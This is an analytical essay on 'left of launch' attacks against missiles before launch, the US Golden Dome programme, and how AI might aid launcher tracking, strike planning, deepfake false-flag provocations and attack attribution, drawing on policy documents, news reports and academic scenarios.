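Hacking, jamming, corrupted data, sabotage and ordinary air strikes can all help keep an enemy's missiles on the ground. American planners call such attacks "left of launch", after a timeline that shows launch preparations to the left of the launch and the missile's flight to the right. Interceptors, by contrast, are used after launch.

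### From a memo about costs to Golden Dome

Militaries attacked missiles before launch long before the term "left of launch" existed. During the Second World War, Allied forces destroyed German V-1 flying bombs on their launchers in Belgium and damaged the factories that made them, according to a CSIS history of missile defence.

The term "left-of-launch" seems to have entered public debate through a complaint about costs. On 5 November 2014 the heads of the US Navy and Army, Admiral Jonathan Greenert and General Raymond Odierno, wrote to Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel that missile threats were outpacing American defences. Demand for missile defence was rising sharply while funding was not, according to USNI News (2015). The two chiefs wanted a more affordable approach "incorporating 'left-of-launch' and other non-kinetic means of defense", as quoted in Karako's *The Missile Defeat Review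 in Context*. Non-kinetic means, such as hacking and jamming, work without physical impact. Hagel answered that a review had found the existing policy sound but had recommended updating a 2011 study, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Pentagon plans hard look at missile* (2015).

Congress later required the Pentagon to explain when it would use such attacks. According to the Department of Defense's *Declaratory Policy, Concept of Operations, and Employment Guidelines for Left-of-Launch Capability* (2017), an attack that amounted to a use of force before a conflict began would probably need the president's approval, as self-defence against an imminent missile attack. Once a war has begun, regional commanders may order such attacks as part of the fighting. Gathering intelligence and developing the necessary tools would not necessarily count as a use of force, and the department wanted that work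 done well before a threat appeared.

The published policy names no techniques, and the secret annex is blacked out. The Daily Beast asked two specialists to interpret it. Alexandra Bell of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation read it as an elaborate legal justification for cyber attacks. Vipin Narang, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought it would cover attacking a missile's guidance or command system and corrupting its supply chain.

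The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *2019 Missile Defense Review* made striking missiles before launch, which it called "attack operations", the third part of missile defence, alongside interceptors and passive measures such as hardening bases. It reserved these operations for a conflict "with a rogue state or within a region". The United States would continue to rely on nuclear deterrence against Russia's and China's intercontinental missiles. Congress had already provided more than $700 million for finding and destroying North Korea's mobile missiles and for other regional operations.

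President Trump's executive order of 27 January 2025, *The Iron Dome for America* (Federal Register, 2025), did not include that limit. It called for a shield against "peer, near-peer, and rogue adversaries" and required the plans to include ways to defeat missile attacks "prior to launch". The same order included a guarantee of America's own second strike. The programme is now called Golden Dome.

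It is unclear how much work Golden Dome has done on pre-launch attacks. Its director described its sensors, interceptors and command software to senators without mentioning such attacks (Guetlein, 2026, *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America*). But he told the Washington Examiner that "left of launch counterattacks" would be part of the system, according to The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*. An opinion article in DefenseScoop (2026) urged the programme to fund its own cyber weapons rather than assume other organisations would supply them.

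The programme's finances are also uncertain. Guetlein told senators that Congress had provided about $22.9 billion and that the total through 2035 would be about $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a comparable system would cost $1.2 trillion, based on its own illustrative design (Hussein, 2026). Defense One's *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (2026) reported that by August, about 97% of the $17.5 billion request for 2027 depended on a separate and contentious budget bill. Guetlein called a June test "exceptionally effective", Defense Daily reported, but the first working version is not due until summer 2028. The public record therefore shows that the government wants to be able to stop missiles before launch, but it does not show that Golden Dome can do so.

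### Did sabotage bring down North Korean missiles?

In March 2017 the New York Times reported that President Obama had in 2014 ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme, and that many of the country's missiles had since failed. The New Republic called the tactic effective but gave no evidence. The Daily Beast said the Pentagon's 2017 policy appeared to confirm the Times's account of American interest in such attacks, but a policy that permits them does not show that they caused any particular failure.

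Even the Times's original report included sceptics, who pointed out that manufacturing errors and incompetence also make missiles fail. North Korea was rapidly testing new designs, and new missiles often fail. By the usual public count, its intermediate-range Musudan failed in seven of eight flights in 2016.

That record looks suspicious only if the missile was otherwise fairly reliable. If its natural failure rate was 50%, seven or more failures in eight flights would happen by chance about 4% of the time. If the rate was 80%, which is possible for a rushed design, that many failures would happen about half the time. Outsiders don't know the natural rate, so they can't tell from the failures alone whether the missile was sabotaged.

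Whatever happened to the Musudan, it did not stop the wider programme. In 2017 North Korea fired two missiles of a newer type, the Hwasong-12, over Japan. According to the 2019 review, the country had come close to being able to threaten the American homeland. Sabotage may have delayed the programme, or affected one type of missile but not the next.

Even proven sabotage of a missile test would be weak evidence that the same kind of attack would work in a war. A saboteur usually has to stop only one missile in a test, and can try again at the next one. In a nuclear war, the attacker would have to stop every missile at about the same time.

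Physical attacks have a clearer record. The New Republic reports that American and Israeli bombing severely damaged Iran's missile production in 2026. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, so missing some missiles did not risk nuclear retaliation.

### Finding the launchers

Missiles on submarines and trucks are the hardest to target because, unlike those in silos, they move. The 1991 Gulf War showed how hard mobile missiles are to find. American and allied aircraft hunted Iraq's Scud launchers for weeks, but the US Air Force's later survey of the war found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed any mobile launchers, rather than decoys, trucks or other objects that looked like them.

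According to the 2019 review, such a hunt requires constant surveillance in all weather, fast processing of targeting data and weapons that arrive quickly. AI helps most with the processing, because it can search satellite images far faster than human analysts.

A hypothetical example shows how much this could help. Suppose analysing an image takes 20 minutes and the weapon takes another 10 to arrive. By then, a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where the satellite saw it, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If AI cuts the analysis to one minute, the area shrinks to about 170 square kilometres. But the launcher could still have moved some 7 kilometres, so the attacker would need to keep watching it and redirect the weapon in flight.

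Identifying launchers is another problem. If 20 launchers were hidden among 20,000 ordinary trucks, software that recognised 99% of launchers and wrongly flagged 1% of trucks would flag about 20 launchers and 200 trucks. Tracking the flagged vehicles over time would rule out many of the trucks. Good decoys would be harder to rule out, because their makers design them to look and behave like launchers. A launcher parked in a tunnel would not appear in the images.

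Even so, mobile missiles may be losing some of their protection. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how AI surveillance, long-range drones and very fast weapons could together put even mobile missiles and submarines at somewhat greater risk. Such tracking concerns Shanahan even if it works poorly, as long as the other side believes it works. Shanahan adds that the danger would be greater if a state linked the tracking software to automated decisions or launches.

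### Predicting a launch

An attacker also needs to know when the missiles are about to be launched. Predicting this would matter legally as well as militarily, because the Pentagon's 2017 policy lists the probability of an attack among the factors that make a threat "imminent". A program's estimate could therefore become part of the case for using force.

The best-known commercial example comes from Rhombus Power, an American company that has tracked North Korean launches for an unnamed government client. The New Republic reports that one of its products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, 25,000 of them correct. That 78% success rate means little unless we know what the product was predicting. If a country launched missiles on 20 days a year, predicting "no launch" every morning would be right about 95% of the time but miss every launch.

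Prediction can also calm a crisis. Rhombus officials told Politico that they had identified activity at Pakistani bases that India could have mistaken for nuclear preparations, and that this had helped reduce tension. They are the only source for this account.

Meanwhile, missile launches are coming with less warning. Guetlein told senators that North Korea had repeatedly tested solid-fuel missiles, which crews can launch with less visible preparation than liquid-fuel ones. AI may detect fainter signs of an upcoming launch, but there would be fewer signs to detect and less time to act on them.

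### Choosing a weapon

| Means | What AI may add | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Faster discovery of flaws | A repair, a back-up system or a missile without the flaw |
| Jamming | Faster responses to unfamiliar signals | Buried cables, or launch authority given in advance |
| Sabotage of parts | Analysis of suppliers and their weak points | Inspection, varied suppliers and the difficulty of timing a failure |
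| Air or missile strike | Faster location of targets | Movement, tunnels and decoys |

Hacking usually requires access that an attacker must obtain long beforehand. Strikes need less preparation in secret but often depend on allies. A speaker at CSIS's *Golden Dome One Year In* noted that American left-of-launch options rely on access to foreign bases and airspace.

Planners would probably combine several means of attack. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents describing a secret American Cold War programme called CANOPY WING. It reportedly included jamming Soviet communications just before an attack, precision strikes on command bunkers and computer-simulated voices giving false orders. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) considers it unlikely that anyone planned to disable Soviet communications without also attacking Soviet nuclear forces. If only its communications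 had been attacked, the Soviet Union would have restored them, concluded that an attack was coming and prepared to fire.

This weakens the claim that hacking and jamming are a gentle alternative to a strike. That may be true when they stop a single missile, but against a whole arsenal their effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would be under pressure to destroy the missiles before the enemy recovered.

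### Knowing whether it worked

AI can quickly find craters and wreckage by comparing images taken before and after a bombing raid, but it may not be able to tell whether the wreckage was a launcher or a decoy.

A cyber attack on a missile may leave no visible damage, so the attacker may be unable to tell whether it worked. If the missile stays on its launcher, the attack may have disabled it, or its crew may not have been ordered to fire. The attacker might find reports of a fault on the enemy's network, but an enemy who had noticed the intrusion could fake them. The attacker could be certain the attack had failed only when a missile took off.

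A second attempt is difficult because the attacker doesn't know which missiles still work, and must either attack all of them again or trust that the first attempt worked. Better image analysis cannot reveal the condition of software inside a closed launcher.

### Twenty launchers

Suppose a small nuclear state has 20 launchers with one missile each, and an attack has a 90% chance of disabling each launcher, independently of the others. On average, two launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If that 90% rises to 99%, the chance that none survives rises to about 82%.

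| Launchers | Chance of disabling each | Survivors on average | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 20 | 99% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 200 | 90% | 20 | Practically zero |
| 200 | 99% | 2 | 13% |

These figures are hard to reach because the attacker must find each launcher, reach it in time and make the attack work. If the three steps are equally difficult, each must succeed 96.5% of the time to give 90% overall, and 99.7% of the time to give 99%. AI that greatly improved the search but not the other two steps might make little difference to the result.

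The calculation changes if all 20 missiles contain the same software flaw. If a single exploit has a 90% chance of disabling every missile and a 10% chance of disabling none, the average number of survivors is still two, but the attacker will face either no missiles or all 20.

A leader might find this bet much more tempting than a 12% chance from 20 separate attacks. But the 90% would be a judgement, because the attacker could not fully test the exploit. The attacker's engineers could try it on a copy of the missile, but the copy might differ from the real one in a small, decisive way. Trying it on a real missile during a test flight could alert the enemy's engineers. If North Korean engineers suspected sabotage after 2014, each odd failure gave them something to investigate.

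North Korea has some protection against a flaw shared across its missiles, because it has both liquid-fuel and solid-fuel missiles and has worked on launching them from submarines as well as trucks.

### A weapon that works best in secret

Erik Gartzke of the University of California, San Diego, and Jon Lindsay think secrecy is the main danger. A state can show off its nuclear weapons without making them less useful, because its enemy has no good defence against them. Showing them helps to keep the peace, since each side can see how much damage a war would do. But if a state reveals how a cyber weapon works, its target can repair the flaw the weapon exploits. Gartzke and Lindsay therefore argue that such weapons are better for "winning than warning".

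In a hypothetical crisis, one state has secretly found a way to disable all 20 of its opponent's missiles. It wants the opponent to know this and back down, but a vague claim might sound like a bluff and a detailed one would reveal the flaw, so it says nothing. The opponent believes its missiles work, so it expects the attacker to fear retaliation and refuses to compromise. The attacker also refuses, because it thinks the chance of retaliation is only 10%. Each side waits for the other to give way, and war becomes more likely than if both had known the truth.

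Many other analysts worry more about a victim that discovers the attack and fires before losing its weapons. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that this could happen, but point out that a victim that learns of its weakness might compromise instead. They consider an undetected attack the more insidious threat. Their argument is deductive, but researchers have since put wargame players in a similar position.

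The United States can partly solve this problem by announcing that it has left-of-launch weapons without revealing the flaw they exploit. Rivals then know that some of their missiles may not work, which should reduce false confidence. But a rival that cannot find the flaw may build more missiles or give commanders advance authority to fire them.

If AI let a state find new flaws within days, a possibility the 2016 paper did not cover, the state would lose less by revealing one and could use a demonstration as a warning. But its opponent could use similar AI to search for the remaining flaws. The attacker would also have to regain access to the missile system, which would probably take longer than finding another flaw.

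### Relieving the interceptors

Supporters of left-of-launch attacks imagine a president who has good evidence that North Korea is about to fire a nuclear missile. Without a way to stop it on the ground, the president could only rely on interceptors or order a much larger attack. Disabling the missile might save a city without anyone using a nuclear weapon. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, which is mostly pessimistic, accepts that precise conventional weapons could give leaders options below the nuclear threshold.

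Supporters also argue that defenders would need fewer interceptors if fewer missiles were launched. The 2019 review planned for 64 long-range interceptors to defend the United States. If commanders fired four at each incoming missile, they could engage only 16 missiles. If an earlier attack had left an enemy able to launch just two of its 20 missiles, commanders would need eight interceptors.

The two defences are much more effective together. Suppose there are enough interceptors for every missile, and each missile that launches has an 80% chance of being shot down:

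| Defence against 20 missiles | Missiles that get through on average | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors only | 4 | 1% |
| Attack before launch only (90% effective) | 2 | 12% |
| Both | 0.4 | 67% |

This is the strongest part of the case for left-of-launch attacks, because neither defence has to be nearly perfect. But it leaves a one-in-three chance that at least one nuclear weapon gets through, so a president could not safely start a war on that basis.

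### Why critics see a first strike

The same table looks very different to a state that relies on those 20 missiles for its second strike. An enemy could attack them first and use its interceptors against the few that remained. Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that the 2019 review had created something closer to a first-strike capability than to traditional deterrence, according to The New Republic. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which campaigns for missile defence, also used similar language, describing the strategy in the 2014 memo as based on a preemptive strike.

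The Pentagon's legal distinction between stopping an imminent attack and starting a war is real, but it depends on what American leaders know and intend, which the other side cannot see.

*Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* predicts that threatened states will consider launch on warning, preemptive attacks and predelegation. North Korea has already moved in this direction with a law, adopted in September 2022, that calls for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers its nuclear command system. Nobody outside the country knows how its forces would carry out such a strike, but the law is aimed at the kind of attack that American policy describes.

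States with small arsenals face the greatest pressure to fire early. A state that expected to lose 90% of its 20 launchers could fire 20 missiles immediately or about two later. A state with 200 launchers would still have about 20 after losing the same share, which is enough for devastating retaliation. Left-of-launch attacks are therefore most likely to work against the states with the most reason to fire first.

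### The Russian and Chinese objection

Russia and China objected to left-of-launch attacks on 8 May 2025, a little over three months after Trump's order. Their *Joint Statement by the People's Republic of China and the Russian Federation* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls Golden Dome "deeply destabilizing", partly because it would encourage weapons that defeat missiles before launch. The two governments said that some nuclear states were planning supposedly preemptive attacks that were "in fact a first strike", after which missile defences would deal with "a radically weakened retaliatory strike".

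China and Russia claim that this policy obstructs nuclear arms control (Liang 2025, *China, Russia Sharpen 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Critique*). In May 2026, they called Golden Dome "a clear threat to strategic stability" (Wang, *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses 'clear threat' to stability*). They also called Washington irresponsible for not working to replace a landmark nuclear treaty, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

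Both governments have reasons to exaggerate. Russia has its own missile defences around Moscow, with 68 nuclear-armed interceptors by the Pentagon's 2019 count. China is building hundreds of solid-fuel intercontinental missiles, according to Guetlein, and it began expanding its arsenal before anyone proposed Golden Dome. But their reading of the American plans has a basis in the executive order, which names peer adversaries and calls for defeating missiles before launch in the same list of requirements.

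The United States is nowhere near being able to disarm Russia in this way. Russia has hundreds of missiles, many with several warheads, and some are on submarines at sea. An attacker with a 99% chance of disabling each of 200 launchers would have only a 13% chance of disabling them all. The Congressional Budget Office concluded that the shield it studied could not "fully counter a large attack" by Russia or China, according to The Washington Times (2026). But Russian and Chinese planners also have to consider what American weapons might be able to do in 20 years.

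China is the harder case because the United States might attack Chinese missiles without intending to threaten China's nuclear deterrent. The 2019 review allows attacks before launch in a regional conflict, and the 2017 policy lets regional commanders order them once a war has begun. In a war over Taiwan, American forces would have strong reasons to attack the missiles threatening their ships and bases. Guetlein told senators that China's new missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. An American commander might therefore disable a launcher to protect an airbase, and leaders in Beijing might think an attack on their nuclear forces had begun.

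## False-flag attacks and wars provoked by a third party

A false-flag attack is meant to make its victim blame the wrong country. If the victim and the country it blames both have nuclear weapons, an attacker who has none could in theory start a nuclear war between them. This differs from the case in which the United States disables a Chinese launcher to protect an airbase, where China might misread the purpose of the attack but would know who was responsible.

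### A Cold War idea revived

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, strategists feared that a small nuclear power would deliberately set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They called this catalytic war, after the chemical catalyst, which starts a reaction and comes out unchanged. *A theory of catalytic war* (Kobe, 1962) describes a third party attacking one nuclear power, the victim blaming the other, and each retaliation provoking the next. Some scholars thought a small state might want the superpowers to ruin each other so that it could dictate how the war ended.

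Many others considered the plan unworkable. Fred Iklé, who later criticized launch on warning, pointed out in 1960 that a superpower that discovered the plot would almost certainly destroy the plotters. The plotters might also die in the war they had started. Over time, better warning systems and communication between Washington and Moscow made such a plot even harder to carry out.

Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that digital tools have made such a war plausible again. A hacker or forger could provoke one without a bomb, by creating a false alarm that convinces one state that another is about to strike. Terrorists might also worry less about retaliation than a small state would.

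Johnson concedes in a note that less sophisticated groups cannot attack a nuclear command network directly. He expects AI to help them mainly by letting them manipulate the information that reaches leaders in a crisis. He deliberately leaves motives aside, and this omission matters because very few groups want a nuclear war. More groups might want to embarrass a government or prolong a crisis, and they could cause more escalation than they intended.

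Johnson illustrates the danger with fictional scenarios that all begin in a crisis between two nuclear-armed rivals. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy, published a short version. *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age* (Johnson, 2022) gives more detail and names the countries. Several scenarios end when a state "escalates" or strikes with unspecified weapons, so some later steps in the tables below are not in his text.

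### A hacker who makes two states blame each other

In the 2022 version, the United States and China have just begun fighting in the South China Sea. A third party, perhaps a terrorist group or a state's proxy, interferes with both countries' early-warning satellites, and each government blames the other. The United States raises its nuclear alert and sends malware into China's conventional command network. The malware accidentally disables part of China's nuclear command network. China fears losing control of its weapons and launches a limited nuclear strike on American bases in Guam.

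| What must happen | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| The third party disrupts or deceives both countries' satellites | The difficulty of reaching two separate, closely guarded systems |
| Each government blames the other | Forensic evidence, or the discovery that both lost satellites at once |
| The United States retaliates against a Chinese command network | A decision to wait, or to respond in some other way |
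| The malware disables part of China's nuclear network | Separation between the networks |
| China decides that an attack on its nuclear forces has begun | Back-up links, or an American explanation that China believes |
| China uses nuclear weapons first | China's no-first-use promise, its conventional missiles or its leaders' caution |
| The United States replies with nuclear weapons | A conventional response or a ceasefire |

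Johnson adds a step that his story does not need, in which China hands launch authority in advance to remote systems supported by AI. This is hard to reconcile with his own 2021 article, in which he found no public evidence that Beijing had delegated such authority to anyone.

A double-sided attack of this kind could expose the third party, because each government knows that it did not attack the other's satellites. If American officials learned that China's satellites had failed too, they would have a strong reason to suspect a third party, and Chinese officials would have the same reason if they learned of the American failures. But each government would have to believe the other's report of its losses in the middle of a war.

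### Fake evidence of missile movements

In the second scenario, Russian proxies exploit a crisis between the United States and China. They flood social media and open-source mapping sites with false satellite images and location data that show Chinese DF-26 launchers moving. These missiles can carry nuclear or conventional warheads and reach American bases in the Pacific. American officials cannot tell whether the reports are true and are under public pressure to act. The officials plant malware in several Chinese missile launchers and let China find out. China does not know how many more of its missiles are infected, so it attacks American forces while it still can.

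| What must happen | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| The fakes spread before anyone exposes them | Fresh images of the same places |
| American officials believe them or cannot rule them out | The government's own satellites and intercepted communications |
| They take the movement for preparation to attack | Signs of an exercise, or of an attempt to protect the launchers |
| The United States sabotages Chinese missiles and reveals it | A president's refusal, or lack of access to the missiles |
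| China decides to fire before it loses more missiles | Confidence in its other forces |
| One side uses nuclear weapons | Conventional warheads on the DF-26s, and a conventional reply |

The sabotage is the least convincing step. Schneider expects that planting a hidden weakness in an enemy's weapons would take years, so the United States could hardly start during the crisis. The Modern War Institute version involves no sabotage. The deceived state, under pressure from its own military command, launches what it believes is a preemptive strike. That sequence of events is shorter and more dangerous, particularly if the strike hits launchers that might carry nuclear warheads.

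The United States is also an odd choice of victim, because it can photograph the garrisons itself. A state with few satellites would depend more on commercial and public images, which are the easiest for a forger to imitate.

Johnson acknowledges in a note that the plot could fail. Software might expose the fakes in time, or the accused state might reassure its rival through diplomatic channels. He thinks the fakes would be very hard to contain once they had spread widely.

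### A deepfake in an intelligence system

In the third scenario, a state wants two of its rivals to fight. It hires hackers to forge a video of the first rival's commanders planning a surprise attack on the second, and to leak it into the second rival's AI-assisted intelligence system. The second rival strikes first, and the falsely accused state, afraid of losing its leaders, strikes back.

| What must happen | What could stop it |
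|---|---|
| The video convinces people who know the commanders | Mistakes in voices, ranks, places or procedures |
| The hackers get it into the intelligence system | Access controls and records of where each file came from |
| Software and analysts pass it upwards | An analyst who asks for the source |
| Leaders believe it without other evidence | The absence of alerts, movements and radio traffic that a real plan would produce |
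| They attack, instead of raising their own alert | Time, and confidence that their forces would survive |
| Either the attack or the reply is nuclear | Conventional options on both sides |

When a fake is public, journalists, rival governments and the people shown in it can all point out mistakes. If a fake arrived as secret intelligence, nobody outside the agency would see it, and the accused commanders could not deny a conversation they had never heard about. The agency's analysts would have to catch it themselves. If a language model had already reduced the video to a line in a summary, the analysts might not know there was a video to check.

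Johnson declines to estimate how likely any of this is. He writes that each of the 2022 scenarios supports his hypothesis that new technology makes nuclear rivals more likely to use force in ways that could turn nuclear. But an invented scenario can only show that a chain of events is conceivable.

A plot that depends on many doubtful steps is unlikely to succeed, but a crisis can make every step more likely at once. As an invented example, suppose a plot has six steps, each with a 30% chance of succeeding if the earlier ones have. The whole plot succeeds about once in 1,400 attempts. If a crisis raises each chance to 70%, the plot succeeds about once in nine. Making each step less than three times as likely has made the whole plot about 160 times as likely.

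### What has happened so far

On 20 December 2016 the website AWD News published an invented story in which Israel's defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. Three days later Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, answered on Twitter that "Israel forgets Pakistan is a Nuclear state too", according to The Daily Star's *Duped by fake news, Pakistan minister makes nuke threat to Israel* (2016). Israel's defence ministry said publicly the next day that the story was false.

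A minute's checking would have exposed the story as fake. Millennium Post's *Fake news report leads Pakistan minister to issue nuke threat against Israel* (2016) recounted that the story attributed the threat it reported to a former minister, and that the same site carried a headline about Hillary Clinton staging a military coup. Nobody has established who wrote the story or why, so it may not have been meant to provoke anyone. The incident still shows that a senior official of a nuclear-armed state can fall for a crude fake. Pakistan and Israel were not in a crisis with each other, and there is no public sign that either changed the readiness of its forces.

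In 2017 American troops and their families in South Korea received text messages ordering non-combatants to leave the country. The US military quickly warned that the messages were fake. Johnson suggests that during a crisis, another government might have read such an evacuation as a sign of imminent war. North Korea might have drawn that conclusion if it had seen families packing, even if the messages had deceived the Americans only briefly.

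The best-documented false flag in hacking is Olympic Destroyer, malware that disrupted thousands of computers supporting the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018. It contained a hidden record of the tools used to build it. SecurityWeek reported that this record exactly matched one in malware from Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. Other researchers saw similarities with Chinese groups.

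Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found the match four days after the attack and thought it too good to be true. Its analysts compared the record with the program and found that the program had been built with much newer tools than the record listed, so someone must have copied the record from Lazarus. They then found that another copy of the malware, apparently built less than two hours after the attack on the Games' hotels, had a genuine record. The attackers had probably been in a hurry and forgotten to forge it.

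Even after the forgery was exposed, Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* described the true author as an open question, though some clues resembled the habits of Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group. In October 2020, two years and eight months after the opening ceremony, a US grand jury charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over a series of attacks that included Olympic Destroyer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*. The charges remain accusations. The UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) stated that the GRU had tried to pass itself off as North Korean and Chinese hackers.

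Olympic Destroyer was probably not the GRU's first false-flag attack. In 2015 hackers calling themselves the CyberCaliphate, supposedly supporters of Islamic State, forced the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air. In *UK exposes Russian cyber attacks*, the UK government later listed CyberCaliphate among the names it associated with the GRU.

None of these episodes led to war. But the record is biased because it includes only the false flags that somebody exposed, and an undetected one would be recorded as an attack by the country it framed.

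### What AI gives the attacker

The British government's test on a simulated company network suggests that AI makes the hacking itself easier. This helps an attacker who wants to break into a hotel's computers under a false name much more than one who wants to reach a warning satellite.

AI might also help a hacker imitate another group, but there is no well-documented case of a group using it this way. Language models write fluently in many styles, in both code and prose. The Olympic Destroyer forgery failed partly because the forgers were careless, and a forger using AI might make fewer mistakes of that kind.

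Accidental resemblances between attacks may matter more than deliberate false flags. Cisco Talos' *Who Wasn't Responsible for Olympic Destroyer?* points out that two unrelated groups can use code from the same source, which makes their attacks look alike. If many groups get their code from the same few AI models, a resemblance between two programs will be weaker evidence of who wrote them.

The evidence on fake video and audio is much better. Byman, Gao and colleagues already thought in *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (2023) that nearly anyone in a conflict could make fake recordings of an opponent's political and military leaders. Wilde judged in *Pyrite or Panic?* (June 2025) that such fakes had become easier to make and harder to tell from genuine recordings.

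*How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025) gives two wartime examples. In 2022 a widely shared video appeared to show Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling Ukrainians to put down their weapons. In 2023 a fake broadcast led people to believe that Vladimir Putin had declared full mobilisation. Zelensky and the Kremlin could each deny the fake at once, and events confirmed their denials when Ukrainians kept fighting and Russia did not mobilise.

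A more worrying example comes from the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. An AI-altered video showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft, and some Indian news outlets reported the admission as real without checking it. Fact-checkers later found that the video was doctored footage of one of his press conferences. Neither government is known to have acted on the video, but it circulated during combat between two nuclear-armed neighbours.

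AI may help a forger most through speed. A single fake video invites doubt, but AI can quickly produce documents, satellite images and eyewitness reports that seem to confirm it, along with the online accounts that post them. An official who looks for a second source may then find one made by the same forger. Even without AI, a false story can be easier to find than its correction. NTI's *Fake News, Real Consequences* describes a web search about American nuclear weapons supposedly moving from Turkey to Romania, in which the false story was the top result and the denials were further down.

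### What AI gives the investigator

Investigators look for code, working habits and infrastructure that an attack shares with earlier ones. AI should speed this up considerably, because a model can quickly read a large program and compare it with thousands of others. Checking whether a program matches its own hidden records, as Kaspersky did, seems well suited to automation. If a forger's AI left regular traces of its own, those would also help investigators, though a careful forger would look for them too.

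Fewer resources have gone into detecting fake media than into making it. Hany Farid, a computer scientist who specialises in digital forgeries, once estimated that 100 to 1,000 times as many people were working on manipulating content as on detecting it. The estimate is old (Johnson quoted it in 2021), but forgers still have an advantage because they can test a fake against public detectors before using it.

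Governments can also check a recording by asking who supplied it, where it has been and whether the people in it were in that place on that day. Wilde likewise puts more weight on strengthening institutions than on digital fixes. Institutional checks worked against a Russian claim in October 2022 that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visited the sites Russia had named and reported within two weeks that they had found no sign of one.

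AI is less help in obtaining evidence. Kaspersky's analysts could examine a server in a South Korean hotel because they had been given access to it. The American prosecutors had help from South Korea, Ukraine, Georgia, New Zealand and Britain, as well as from Google, Cisco, Facebook and Twitter. A state whose nuclear warning system had just failed would probably not invite foreigners or private companies to inspect it. Even with excellent tools, its own investigators might have very little to compare the evidence with.

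### How a crisis distorts attribution

Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack. Officials have an opinion about who is probably responsible before forensic work begins, and in a crisis they suspect the rival. This initial opinion strongly affects their conclusion, as a calculation with invented figures shows.

Suppose investigators would be five times as likely to find certain forensic evidence if a third party were guilty as if the rival were. Finding it divides the odds of the rival's guilt by five. For an official who began 50% sure that the rival did it, the odds fall from 1 to 1 to 1 to 5, or 17%. For an official who began 90% sure, they fall from 9 to 1 to 9 to 5, which is still 64%.

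| Belief in the rival's guilt at the start | Belief after 5-to-1 evidence for a third party | Evidence needed to bring it down to 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | 5 to 1 |
| 75% | 38% | 15 to 1 |
| 90% | 64% | 45 to 1 |
| 99% | 95% | 495 to 1 |

Both officials have reasoned correctly from the evidence, but the second needs far more of it, just when investigators have the least time to find it.

Rivals attack each other more often in a crisis, so starting at 90% may be reasonable. But a third party who wants to start a war will also wait for a crisis. If a crisis makes attacks by the rival nine times as common and doesn't change how often impostors attack, an official who would normally be 50% sure the rival is responsible should start at 90%. If impostors also attack three times as often, the official should start at 75%, and the 5-to-1 evidence lowers that to 38%. Officials who consider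 only the greater danger from their rival will overestimate the chance that it is responsible.

Bias can make this worse. Johnson quotes the political scientist Robert Jervis's observation that a leader who expects hostility "will see ambiguous information as confirming this image". If the official who began at 90% treated 5-to-1 evidence as only 2-to-1, they would end at 82% instead of 64%.

A denial from the accused government is almost useless as evidence, because guilty and innocent governments both deny responsibility. Known false flags weaken it further, because a guilty state can always claim that someone framed it. An innocent state would have to offer something that a guilty one could not easily fake, such as access to its records or military action against the real attackers. Johnson mentions such military action in connection with nuclear terrorism.

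Officials may also accept a false alarm more readily in a crisis. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States took seriously a false report of an imminent Soviet attack, as the Modern War Institute article notes, but did not fire.

### Why most false flags would fail

Sceptics can point to a long record of hacking with very little escalation. In an interview for Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), Schneider said that theories about nuclear weapons rest on little evidence because states so rarely use them. Cyber operations happen all the time, so she thinks it "a little irresponsible" to claim that they will lead to nuclear war without looking at their record. Studies of that record have not linked cyber operations to more violent crises.

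Retaliation for a hack is also rarely urgent. The United States responded to Olympic Destroyer in part with an indictment that took more than two years, and the delay made nobody less safe. Even a leader who wrongly blamed a rival could wait a week before responding.

Believing that a rival carried out a hack is also very different from believing that it is about to launch missiles. Suppose an official is 64% sure that the rival is guilty and thinks there is a 5% chance that a guilty rival is preparing a nuclear strike. There is then about a 3% chance that the hack is part of preparations for a nuclear strike. A risk that high is frightening, but it is a much better reason to raise an alert than to fire.

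Leaders of the larger nuclear powers also have many sources of information. A forged video cannot make missiles appear on radar, so an attacker who wanted to fake those too would have to deceive the sensors at the same time. Iklé's objection also still applies to states, because a government planning to provoke a nuclear war would have to bet its survival on disguising its role better than the GRU did with its Olympic forgery. The GRU has as much experience of disguise as any agency in the world, yet that forgery aroused suspicion within four days.

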